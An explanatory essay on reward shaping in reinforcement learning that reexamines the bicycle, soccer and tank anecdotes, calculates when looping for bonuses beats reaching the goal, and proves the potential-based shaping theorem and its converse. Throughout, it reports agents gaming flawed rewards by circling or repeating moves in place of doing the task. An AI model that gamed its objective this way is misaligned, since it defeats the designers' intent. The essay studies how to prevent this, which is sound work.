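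For comparison, the main subject of Branwen's essay is an anecdote that fails this kind of check. In that story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Branwen collected versions going back decades and could trace none of them to a first-hand report. The versions differed on almost everything, including whose tanks they were and how the researchers discovered the error. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the early 1960s whether a network might merely be detecting brightness, and people who retold it later turned his question into a finding.

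The soccer story has named witnesses. Its central details hardly vary between versions, but this adds little support because all the versions seem to come from the same few words in the 1999 paper.

### How the retellings changed

The names of the witnesses, Andre and Teller, were among the first details lost in retelling. Branwen credited them and cited Ng and colleagues for the story. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely used list of AI systems that satisfied the letter of an objective but missed its point, is based on Branwen's but names only Ng and colleagues. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a paper on rewards for exploration, also cites only their 1999 paper. A reader of either could easily conclude that Ng, Harada and Russell had trained the player themselves. Both also call the player a robot, as Branwen does, although the only soccer players Andre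 and Teller describe in their paper were simulated.

Retellings of the bicycle case contain more errors, even though a first-hand account exists. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent circled its starting point, a kilometre from the goal. In Branwen's version and in *ELLA* (2021), a paper on shaping rewards derived from language, it circles the goal instead. A bonus for approaching the goal would not explain that behaviour, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal stays at the same distance from it, never heads towards it, and so would never receive the bonus.

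Armstrong correctly says that the agent circled near the start, but calls the circles "tiny" when they were 40 to 100 metres across. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the bicycle could obtain "infinite reward" by circling. But with a discount factor below 1, an endless series of equal bonuses has a finite total. At 0.99, the value Randløv used for balancing, a bonus of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

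*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bonus more accurately, as a reward for moving closer to the goal. But it doesn't mention that there was no penalty for moving away, so a reader might think that any reward for progress leads to circling.

The most consequential change is in *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides for a course at Brown University, which presents the extra reward as one for balancing. Rewards for staying upright add up until they outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, and since turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may prefer to go round in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm instead blamed the bonus for heading towards the goal, and their balancing task had no reward for staying up. Parr's version could still happen to a bicycle agent, and the point about risk is a good one.

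The two explanations imply different fixes. Parr suggests adjusting the relative sizes of the rewards, which makes sense if the balancing reward is too large. But with a smaller bonus for approaching the goal, the 1998 agent would still earn a net reward on every lap. A matching penalty for moving away would remove that net reward, but it would not affect a reward for staying upright.

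## When does collecting bonuses pay better than reaching the goal?

An agent that can collect a bonus repeatedly may still pursue its goal. In the corridor of eleven cells, an agent could pace back and forth and earn 0.1 for every step to the right, but walking to the end was still the best policy. The outcome depends on whether an endless series of bonuses has a higher value than the goal, and the discount factor strongly affects that comparison.

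### A loop with a gain of one

Klassen gives a small example of a positive reward cycle in his slides. Four states lie in a line, with the goal beyond the fourth. The agent can move forward or back, and each move earns a reward of −1, except for the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to every forward move before the last. Each of those moves now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back.

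Without discounting, an agent in the first state earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 by going straight to the goal. Each loop it makes first adds 1 to that total, so the agent does best by never finishing. Under the original rewards, each loop would have lowered the total by 2.

Researchers who study undiscounted problems usually assume a condition that rules this out. In Klassen's version, every policy must eventually reach an absorbing state with probability 1. The line of four states violates this condition because an agent can move back and forth between two of them forever. If every move had a small chance of ending the run, the condition would hold and the expected total reward from looping would be finite. A 1% chance per move would reduce the value of later rewards just as a discount factor of 0.99 does.

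With a discount factor below 1, an agent that starts in the first state and loops forever earns

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

and one that goes straight to the goal earns

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

| Discount factor γ | Looping forever | Going straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 103.0 |
| 0.995 | 100.8 | 104.5 |
| 0.999 | 500.8 | 105.7 |

As γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the goal's value hardly changes, but the loop's value grows tenfold and overtakes it just above 0.995. Two designers using the same task and bonus could therefore get opposite behaviour from values of γ that differ only in the third decimal place.

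In the fourth state, the agent is one move away from the 100. If it steps back and then forward again, it earns −1 + 2γ but delays the 100 by two moves, which reduces its discounted reward by 100 × (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, the detour earns 0.98 and the delay loses 1.99, so the agent should finish. At γ = 0.999, the detour earns almost 1 and the delay loses only 0.20, so the agent should take the detour. It then faces the same choice in the fourth state, so it should keep repeating the detour forever.

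This also shows that an optimal agent would first collect all three forward bonuses and then loop between the third and fourth states, right next to the goal, rather than at the start as in the table's simple loop.

A designer who had done this arithmetic could fix the example by setting the goal reward to 500, which at γ = 0.999 is just enough to make finishing the better choice. Setting the bonus to 2 or less would also work, because the two moves in a loop carry a total penalty of 2 and would cancel any gain. In the corridor, where moves carry no penalty and γ is 0.9, pacing next to the goal becomes optimal if the bonus exceeds about 0.27. But calculating these limits requires finding the most rewarding loop, which is much harder for a bicycle than for a line of four states.

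### How far ahead would the bicycle agent have to look?

A discount factor applies to steps, so its effect in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. The *horizon* is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, after which a reward counts for about 37% of its full value. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, which takes 100 seconds if the agent acts once a second and one second if it acts a hundred times a second.

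The same comparison applies to the bicycle, which moved at v = 2.8 metres per second and started 1,000 metres from its goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and receives no separate reward at the goal. Since a lap is π times as long as its diameter, a circling agent earns v/π per second on average, or about 0.9, whatever the circle's radius. An agent that rides straight to the goal earns v, or 2.8 per second, but only until it arrives after T = 357 seconds.

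Let τ be the horizon in seconds. If the horizon is much longer than a lap, the discounted totals are approximately

circling: vτ / π

riding straight: vτ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

The bicycle's speed and the bonus size appear in both totals and cancel out. Circling yields more reward than riding straight to the goal if e^(−T/τ) is greater than 1 − 1/π. This requires a horizon τ more than 2.6 times the duration T of the straight ride, or about 930 seconds for this bicycle.

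A reward at the goal raises the threshold. If reaching the goal earned another 1,000, as much as all the bonuses along the way, circling would earn more than stopping there only with a horizon of at least about 1,960 seconds. If the bonus was a fixed amount for every step towards the goal, the threshold drops to about 515 seconds, because a circling agent collects the bonus half the time.

The agent probably looked ahead about one second, in which the bicycle travels less than three metres. This estimate combines Randløv's discount factor of 0.99 for the balancing task with the time step of 0.01 seconds in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003), where Lagoudakis and Parr used a simulator they obtained from Randløv and Alstrøm. For circling to earn more reward than reaching the goal at that time step, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99999.

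Randløv and Alstrøm may have used other values for the ride to the goal, but only very different ones would change the result. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth more than riding to the goal only if the agent makes a decision about once every nine seconds, or every five seconds with the fixed bonus. That is too infrequent to control a bicycle, especially for a beginner that falls within seconds. Unless the discount factor was extremely close to 1, riding straight was worth more than circling even under the flawed reward.

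### An optimal policy or a habit?

*Examples of AI's behaving badly* gives the usual explanation, that the agent circled because it was not penalised for riding away from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm gave the same explanation. The missing penalty explains why a lap earned a net reward, but riding straight to the goal would have earned more. Randløv and Alstrøm also wrote that the reinforcement function rewarded the circling, but this would be true even if another behaviour earned more.

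Circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point are a poor way to collect this bonus. On a long, thin oval that points at the goal, the agent would spend nearly half its time riding straight towards the goal and earn almost v/2 per second, compared with v/π on a circle. An agent with a very long horizon that knew its distance from the goal could do better still by riding most of the kilometre first, collecting the bonus all the way, and then looping near the end, like the agent in the line of four states.

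The circles look more like a habit the learner failed to break. On the half of the lap that led away from the goal, the agent earned nothing, and at the start of that half the next bonus was 22 to 56 seconds away. At a hundred steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward 22 seconds away is discounted to less than a billionth of its value. Eligibility traces would not have carried credit across the gap either, since Randløv puts their typical half-life at about 35 steps, which is a third of a second here. So for most of the outward half, the agent had no learned reason to turn back. It could hold the slight lean that kept it upright and ride round the circle until it faced the goal again.

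On the inward half of the circle, even an agent with a one-second horizon could have gained by staying pointed at the goal. But it had to change its lean to do so, and a clumsy attempt could end in a fall and a reward of −1. If attempts to straighten up often ended in falls, circling may have been the best policy the agent could manage with its current skill, though a better rider would have earned more.

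This account is an inference, but if it is right, the missing penalty for riding away would have helped for a different reason. When an agent has a long horizon, the penalty matters because it cancels the bonuses the agent collects on each lap. An agent with a horizon of one second never takes a whole lap into account. The penalty helps this agent by giving it immediate feedback on the half of the lap where it otherwise gets no information about its heading.

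The results of Lagoudakis and Parr support this second role. Their agent received a reward of 0.01 for each metre it moved closer to the goal and lost 0.01 for each metre it moved away. A second shaping reward depended on the change in the square of the bicycle's tilt, which gave the agent early warning of a fall. They used a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a horizon of five steps, or a twentieth of a second. After 5,000 short practice rides, the bicycle reached the goal about 95% of the time, and successful rides were usually only a little longer than a kilometre. The agent needed very little foresight with such frequent rewards, but when they set the discount factor to 0, every trial ended in an immediate crash.

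However, the reward alone did not produce this success. Lagoudakis and Parr's main method, least-squares policy iteration, repeatedly fits a formula for the Q-values to a fixed set of recorded moves. They also ran ordinary Q-learning with the same formula and sampling procedure, and it never reached the goal, even when it went through the recorded moves 100 times. With those repeated passes, it sometimes kept the bicycle upright for all 72,000 steps of a test, about two kilometres of riding. Removing the net reward for a loop takes away a reason to stay in it, but does not ensure that the learner finds the goal.

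### A learner that got worse with practice

Some learners do find a loop because it is the better policy. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues built a simplified version of the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward when it reached the bottom right. Moves carried no penalty, and they added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. They trained the agent 50 separate times with γ = 0.99, for 100 episodes each. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps.

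The agent's performance got worse as training went on because it learned to repeat a cycle of positive rewards instead of reaching the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not give the size of the goal reward, but the detour calculation from the line of four states gives a rough threshold. Next to the goal, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50, so looping is better than reaching the goal if the goal reward is below about 49. The agent may do even better by pushing against the right-hand wall. The bonus depends on the action it chooses, so if a blocked move leaves it in place, it collects 1 at every step. That is worth 100, so the goal reward would have to exceed 99 for reaching the goal to be better.

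One would expect this decline if the loop was optimal under the shaped reward. Early on, the agent reaches the goal partly by accident, and with more experience it learns to avoid ending the episode. An agent stuck in a habit would more likely perform badly from the start and then either keep performing badly or improve.

Randløv and Alstrøm could have run a similar test on the bicycle by taking an agent that already rode straight to the goal and continuing its training with the one-sided bonus. The agent should eventually have gone back to circling if that was optimal, whereas a careful learner should have kept riding straight if circling was only a habit.

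When a loop is optimal, more training and better learning methods make the agent loop more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor. When the loop is a habit, more exploration or a better learner may be enough to end it, though changing the reward may also help by making the right behaviour easier to find.

A positive reward cycle can also be harmless if the task has no end. In a second experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave an agent a small bonus for pushing a cart in the direction its pole was leaning. The aim was to keep the pole up for 10,000 steps, so an agent that kept collecting bonuses was also doing the task. By the end of training, the agent kept the pole up for about 9,500 steps on average, compared with about 5,100 for an agent without the bonus, with the discount factor tuned separately for each. The shaped reward was still slightly wrong,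 because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have done the original task as well as possible but earned no bonus.

### Why not discount more heavily?

In the line of four states, a designer could stop the looping by reducing γ from 0.999 to 0.99. In the bicycle task, however, a lower γ also makes the agent give less weight to future falls.

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel measured this in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005), using a bicycle that moved at nearly the same speed and an agent that also acted a hundred times a second. The agent earned a reward for turning towards a chosen direction, lost the same amount for turning away from it, and received −1 for a fall. With γ = 0.98, which gives a horizon of half a second, the bicycle reached the goal in all 90 test rides. With γ = 0.95, it soon crashed. They explain that a lower discount factor gives more weight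 to the immediate reward for turning, so the agent turns too sharply and loses its balance. A fall one second away counts for 13% of its full penalty when γ is 0.98, but only 0.6% when γ is 0.95.

They got the same result when they kept γ at 0.98 and made the turning reward ten times larger. When they cut the turning reward to a tenth of its original size, the bicycle turned more slowly and took longer to reach the goal. The turning reward came with a matching penalty, so the agent could not profit by spinning in circles, but it could still crash by collecting the reward too fast.

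## What did the 1999 theorem prove?

A designer can prevent looping by adjusting the sizes of the rewards, but only after working out which loop pays best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can skip this calculation if the shaping reward has a particular form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and sets

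F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This *potential-based shaping* leaves the problem's optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. The potentials can be any numbers, and the designer does not need to know how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

### Height on a round trip

In the simplest case, with no discounting (γ = 1), the shaping reward for a move is the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

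Suppose a hiker earns 1 point for every metre climbed and loses 1 for every metre descended. A walk that ends where it began earns nothing, because the climbs and descents cancel out. Two walks from the same car park to the same summit earn the same amount, even if one is much longer. If the hiker instead loses nothing for descending, walking up and down a small hill all day earns more than climbing the mountain once. The bicycle agent was rewarded in this second way, gaining reward for moving towards the goal and losing none for moving away.

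The word "potential" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that when a force field, such as gravity, is the gradient of a potential, the energy needed to move through it depends only on the start and end points. Physicists call such a field conservative.

Klassen repairs the line of four states by giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A forward move between two of the four states still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, and the final move into the goal gains 0.

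| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for forward moves | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward move before the last | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Backward move | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One step forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first state to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

A loop now lowers the total reward by 2, as it did under the original reward. The agent still gets as much reward for going forward as it did with the plain bonus, and a direct run still earns 106, which is 9 more than under the original reward. But every run from the first state to the goal gains the same 9, even if it wanders back and forth, so the extra reward cannot make one route better than another.

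### What the theorem assumes

Shaping may change only the rewards. If γ is below 1, the theorem requires very little else. The potential has to be bounded, meaning that no state's potential lies beyond some fixed limit, which is always true when the number of states is finite. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats boundedness as a later clarification rather than part of the 1999 theorem.

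If γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing state, the usual condition for undiscounted problems. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the theorem in nearly its original form. In that version, the formula for F must hold for moves from every state except the absorbing one, or from all states when γ is below 1.

The line of four states does not meet the condition about absorbing states, but the repair works anyway. An endless loop loses 2 each round with or without the potentials, so no optimal agent would choose it.

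Ng, Harada and Russell also mention a simpler safe change known from utility theory, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, which only changes the units. Potential-based shaping is more useful to a designer because it can reward some moves and penalise others.

### The proof

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Klassen starts from the Bellman equation of the original problem:

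Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

First, subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right it can go inside the brackets, because the probabilities add up to 1:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ ( max Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

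The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and Φ(s′) is the same for all of them. Lowering every option by the same amount lowers the best option by that amount, so Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The expression Q* − Φ now appears on both sides. Call it Q̂, so that Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. The equation becomes

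Q̂(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, in which the agent receives R + F. So Q̂ solves it.

The last step is to check that the equation has no other bounded solution. Suppose two solutions differ by at most D in any state and for any action. The right-hand side multiplies future values by γ, so the equation implies that they differ by at most γD. If γ is below 1, this is possible only if D is 0. Writing Q′ for the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem and V′ for its optimal values gives

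Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

An optimal policy takes an action with the largest Q-value in each state. Shaping subtracts the same number from every Q-value in a state, so the actions with the largest Q-value stay the same, including any ties. Parr explains that this is because Φ does not depend on the action.

The proof uses only one fact about the transition probabilities, that they add up to 1, so the designer does not have to know them. The theorem would hold for a bicycle with a different fork, or one on ice. It would also hold for a badly chosen potential that is highest at the start and lowest at the goal. Such a potential may slow learning, but the optimal policy is still to ride to the goal.

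When γ is 1, the argument against a second solution fails because it shows only that D is at most D. Other solutions do exist, since adding the same constant to every Q-value in one solution gives another. The absorbing state determines which solution is right, because no reward follows it and its value must therefore be 0 in both problems. V′ = V* − Φ can hold there only if the state's potential is also 0, a condition Klassen adds to the formula.

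Without discounting, only differences between potentials affect the shaping rewards, so there is no contradiction in his example giving the goal a potential of 9. Subtracting 9 from every potential leaves the shaping rewards unchanged and gives the four states potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. The original values of the four states are 97, 98, 99 and 100. Subtracting the new potentials from these values gives 106, 104, 102 and 100, the totals an agent earns by going straight to the goal from each state in the repaired example.

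### Adding up the rewards along a path

The Bellman proof compares Q-values. Following a single run shows where the shaping rewards go, and why the formula contains γ. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its three shaping rewards are

first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, after the way a telescope folds up. For a run of T moves it comes to

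γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't control where it starts, so it can't change this total.

MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) describes the cancellation one state at a time. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on its next move. Because the loss comes one step later, discounting reduces it to γΦ(s′), and the two amounts cancel. The handout also covers the case where the agent receives only the shaping reward. Every policy would then earn the same total and so be optimal.

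Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The amounts then no longer match exactly, and the agent keeps (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for every state it enters. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, that is 0.09 per visit. The progress reward that Lagoudakis and Parr gave their bicycle agent had this form. With their discount factor of 0.8, the leftover was not small. It was a penalty at every step that grew with the distance from the goal. The penalty happened to favour the behaviour they wanted, but the theorem does not strictly cover this form of reward.

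A run that stops after a finite number of moves also leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T). This term may differ between two policies if they can stop in different states or after different numbers of moves. In *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on designing electronic circuits, every run begins with an empty layout, so Φ(s₀) is always the same, but the final layout depends on what the agent does. Bahrpeyma gives the usual precaution of setting the potential of every end state to 0.

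### Can a loop still earn a shaping reward?

With discounting, the comparison to height is inexact. Jenner and colleagues point out that two finite paths earn the same shaping total only if they share a start, an end and a length. The shaping rewards around a loop therefore need not sum to zero. A loop of n moves starting in state s earns a discounted shaping reward of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative.

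In the line of four states with potentials −9, −6, −3 and 0, where the goal has potential 0 and γ = 0.99, moving from the first state to the second earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−6) + 9 = 3.06. Moving back loses 2.91, or 2.88 after discounting for one step. The agent gains a net 0.18 in shaping reward from each loop, and it can repeat the loop any number of times.

Unlike in the bicycle problem, the total shaping reward here is limited. An agent that loops forever collects 9 in shaping rewards. An agent that goes straight to the goal also collects 9 (3.06 + 3.00 + 2.94), in three moves. Looping therefore earns the agent no extra shaping reward, and it still receives the original reward of −1 for every move.

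Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction. The telescoping sum rules out raising the total by looping, but the claim people sometimes make, that potential-based shaping gives no reward for going round in a cycle, is too strong.

Potential-based shaping differs greatly from the plain bonus when the agent looks far ahead. At γ = 0.999, looping endlessly between the first two states is worth 500.8 with the plain bonus. With the potentials it is worth −991, because the agent loses 1 per move, a discounted total of 1,000, and gains only 9 from the potentials. The direct route is worth 105.7 either way.

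### Why near-optimal policies survive too

A guarantee about optimal policies alone would be of limited use, because a learning agent usually finds a fairly good policy rather than an exactly optimal one. A shaping reward might keep the best policy optimal but make a bad policy score nearly as well, and an agent that settled on the bad policy would then do the task badly.

Potential-based shaping avoids this as well. In the proof, replace the best next action with whatever action a given policy π takes, and the same algebra gives

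V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy, good or bad. Mahajan's course notes, also titled *Reward Shaping*, reach this result by a different route, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They check it at the last step, where it is obvious, and then show that if it holds at one step it also holds at the step before.

Since shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same Φ(s), it does not change the difference between any two of them. A policy whose value is 1 below the best in the original problem is still 1 below the best in the shaped problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of shaping preserves the ordering of all policies by return. Mahajan adds that an action's *advantage*, its Q-value minus the value of the state, also stays the same.

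The plain bonus fails this test even where it doesn't change the best behaviour. At γ = 0.99, an agent in the line of four states should go straight to the goal, with or without the bonus of 3. Making one forward-and-back loop first lowers its discounted return by 3.9 under the original reward. Under the plain bonus, the loop lowers it by only 1.0, so a learner with somewhat inaccurate estimates could easily miss the mistake. With potential-based shaping, the difference is 3.9 again.

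### From the "bugs" to the formula

In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

Parr explains how the failures led to the theorem. The bicycle agent and the soccer player could both earn a reward by repeating the same moves. An obvious remedy is to require that the shaping rewards add up to zero over any sequence of moves that ends where it started. Differences in potential meet this requirement automatically when there is no discounting. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) likewise gives the unchanged total reward around a loop as the method's original motivation.

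The telescoping sum also provides a simple test of whether an existing shaping reward could be potential-based. With γ below 1, any two endless runs from the same state must earn the same discounted shaping total. If they don't, no choice of potentials could have produced the reward.

The bicycle's bonus fails the theorem's condition because an agent that rides directly away from the goal forever earns no bonus, while one that circles earns a bonus on every lap. The soccer player's reward fails too, because a player that never goes near the ball earns nothing, while one that vibrates against it earns a reward for each touch.

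The bicycle and soccer rewards both have potential-based versions. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. For the soccer player, Φ could be higher when the player is touching the ball. The player would then gain reward when it made contact and lose reward when it broke contact, so vibrating to touch the ball repeatedly would bring no lasting benefit. It would still have a reason to touch the ball in order to score.

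It is less clear how well this explains the bicycle's behavior. Bahrpeyma writes that the telescoping property prevents the failure Randløv and Alstrøm observed. That is right if the agent circled because circling was optimal. But the simulator's likely settings suggest that the agent learned to circle even though circling was not optimal. If so, the optimal policy was already the right one and did not need the correction the theorem provides.

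The grid world of Harutyunyan and colleagues is a better match, because looping does seem to have been optimal there. A potential-based reward would have removed the incentive to loop.

### Earlier versions of the same mathematics

Other fields had used differences in potential for decades. Gallai suggested a transformation of this kind in 1958, according to *A Potential Reduction Algorithm for Two-person Zero-sum Mean Payoff Stochastic Games* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015). It gives each position v a number x(v) and adds x(v) − x(u) to the payoff for a move from v to u. Apart from the sign, the added term is the shaping reward with γ = 1.

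Boros and colleagues apply it to endless games in which two players and chance determine the next position, and each player cares about the average payoff per move. The added terms telescope to x(start) − x(end). This difference divided by the number of moves goes to zero as the game continues, so the new game is equivalent to the original. *The GKK Algorithm is the Fastest over Simple Mean-Payoff Games* (2021) says that Gallai introduced these potentials for network problems such as finding shortest paths, and that researchers studying such games later "rediscovered" them "numerous times".

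The best-known example in computer science is an algorithm that Donald Johnson published in 1977. It finds the path with the lowest total weight between every pair of points in a network where some links have negative weights. Dijkstra's algorithm finds such paths quickly, but it only works when no weight is negative.

*Johnson's Algorithm*, a lecture by Demaine, Ku and Solomon for an MIT course, first shows that adding the same amount to every link until none is negative can change which route has the lowest total weight, because routes with more links gain more. For example, a route of three links with a total weight of 3 is better than a single link of weight 4, but adding 2 to every link changes the totals to 9 and 6.

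Johnson's method gives each point u a number h(u) instead, and replaces the cost w(u, v) of a link from u to v with

w′(u, v) = w(u, v) + h(u) − h(v)

The h values of the intermediate points cancel, so the length of every route between two given points changes by the same amount, h(start) − h(end), and the shortest route stays the shortest. If the reward for each step is the negative of its length, this is the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = h, no discounting and no randomness.

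To find suitable numbers, the algorithm adds an extra point to the network, with a zero-length link to every other point, and sets h(v) to the length of the shortest route from there to v. No link then has a negative length. Demaine and colleagues note that this is impossible if the network contains a loop with a negative total length, because each trip around the loop would make the route shorter.

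Such a loop is a positive reward cycle. Potential-based shaping cannot remove one, for the same reason that it cannot create one. If the designer's task reward already rewards an agent for going in circles, it will still do so after shaping.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the reinforcement learning counterpart of the shortcut that fails for Johnson. It is harmless in a discounted problem that never ends, where it is the same as giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). But in an undiscounted problem with a goal, it favours longer runs if c is positive and shorter runs if c is negative.

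The closest forerunner is Porteus's *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975), which presents several ways to convert a discounted Markov decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. Porteus wanted to speed up calculation when the transition probabilities and rewards are known, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover them. Even so, Mahajan credits Porteus with the first formal description of reward shaping, under the name "transformation method", and says that Ng, Harada and Russell re-established a similar result 24 years later.

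There is no statement in these accounts that Ng, Harada and Russell drew on Gallai, Johnson or Porteus. The only earlier result in their abstract is the one from utility theory, and the shared word "potential" is weak evidence of a link because it was already common in physics. They may well have found the formula on their own by thinking about loops. They went further than Porteus in one respect, by proving a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

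## Why does no other shaping reward carry the same guarantee?

If a shaping reward F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R such that no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. *Robusta* states this half of the theorem.

The designer fixes F before anyone looks for a task in which it fails, so F has to preserve the optimal policies whatever task reward it is added to. For example, doubling a task's reward R is the same as adding F = R. This never changes that task's optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities, even though R is rarely a difference of potentials. But if the designer adds the same F to a task whose reward is −R/2, the sum is R/2, so the agent seeks out exactly what the task penalises.

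### Two actions that lead to the same state

The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so a shaping reward cannot be potential-based if it differs between two actions that lead from s to the same s′.

Suppose F gives Δ more reward for action a than for action b in state s. We can choose a task where these are the only actions in s, both always lead to s′, and the task reward for a is Δ/2 lower than for b. What happens after s′ doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so b is better by Δ/2 without shaping. Adding F makes a better by Δ/2.

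Harutyunyan and colleagues used a bonus of this kind in a grid world, where the agent earned 1 for choosing to move right or down. In the top right corner, moving right and moving up both run into a wall. If a blocked move leaves the agent in place, both moves have the same result, but only moving right earns the bonus. Even if the task subtracted 0.5 for hitting the right-hand wall, the shaped agent would still prefer hitting it to hitting the top wall.

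The proof would not work with a task reward of zero everywhere. Every policy would then be optimal for the task, so the agent would still be choosing optimally when F led it to prefer a. The difference of Δ/2 in task reward makes that choice a mistake. Any difference between 0 and Δ would also work, so the agent can lose almost Δ by choosing wrongly.

### A direct route and a detour

The remaining case is shaping rewards that do not depend on the action. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove this case in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, modelling their proof on the 1999 one. Their theorem is about games with several players, but the counterexample in the proof depends on only one player's choice.

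It has three states: s, s′ and an absorbing end state. From s, the agent can go straight to the end or go to s′ first. From s′, every action leads to the end. Assume that F pays nothing for staying in the end state. (If it does pay something and γ is below 1, subtract that amount from every shaping reward first. This is the same as adding a constant potential, so it changes nothing that matters here.)

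If F were potential-based, what would its potential be? The end state can have potential 0, so the formula for a move from s to the end reduces to F(s, end) = −Φ(s). The only candidate is therefore

Φ(s) = −F(s, end)

This fits every move into the end state by construction. It may not fit the move from s to s′. Call the discrepancy Δ:

Δ = F(s, s′) − [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

Substituting the candidate for Φ gives

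Δ = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) − F(s, end)

The first two terms are the shaping reward for the detour and the last is the shaping reward for the direct route, so Δ is how much more the agent gets from F by taking the detour. Suppose the task's own reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for any other move.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Δ/2 | 0 |
| Shaping reward | F(s, end) | F(s, end) + Δ |
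| Total | F(s, end) + Δ/2 | F(s, end) + Δ |

Unless Δ is 0, shaping makes the agent choose the route that is worse for the task. The agent takes the detour when Δ is positive and the direct route when Δ is negative.

For example, suppose the bicycle's one-sided bonus was 1 for each metre of progress towards the goal, with no discounting. A ride straight to the goal from d metres away receives a total bonus of d, so the candidate potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is also the potential that would have repaired the reward. For every move towards the goal, the formula gives the same value as the bonus. For a move away, the formula gives a penalty but the bonus is 0, so Δ is exactly the missing penalty.

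From 1,000 metres away, riding straight to the goal earns a bonus of 1,000. Retreating to 1,100 metres before riding to the goal earns 1,100. If the task gives a reward of 50 for going straight there, the direct ride is better by 50 without the bonus and worse by 50 with it.

### What if the designer knows something about the task?

The counterexamples depend on being able to choose the transition probabilities freely. Someone designing a maze robot could object that no action moves the robot across the maze in a single step, so the direct route in the three-state problem could never exist.

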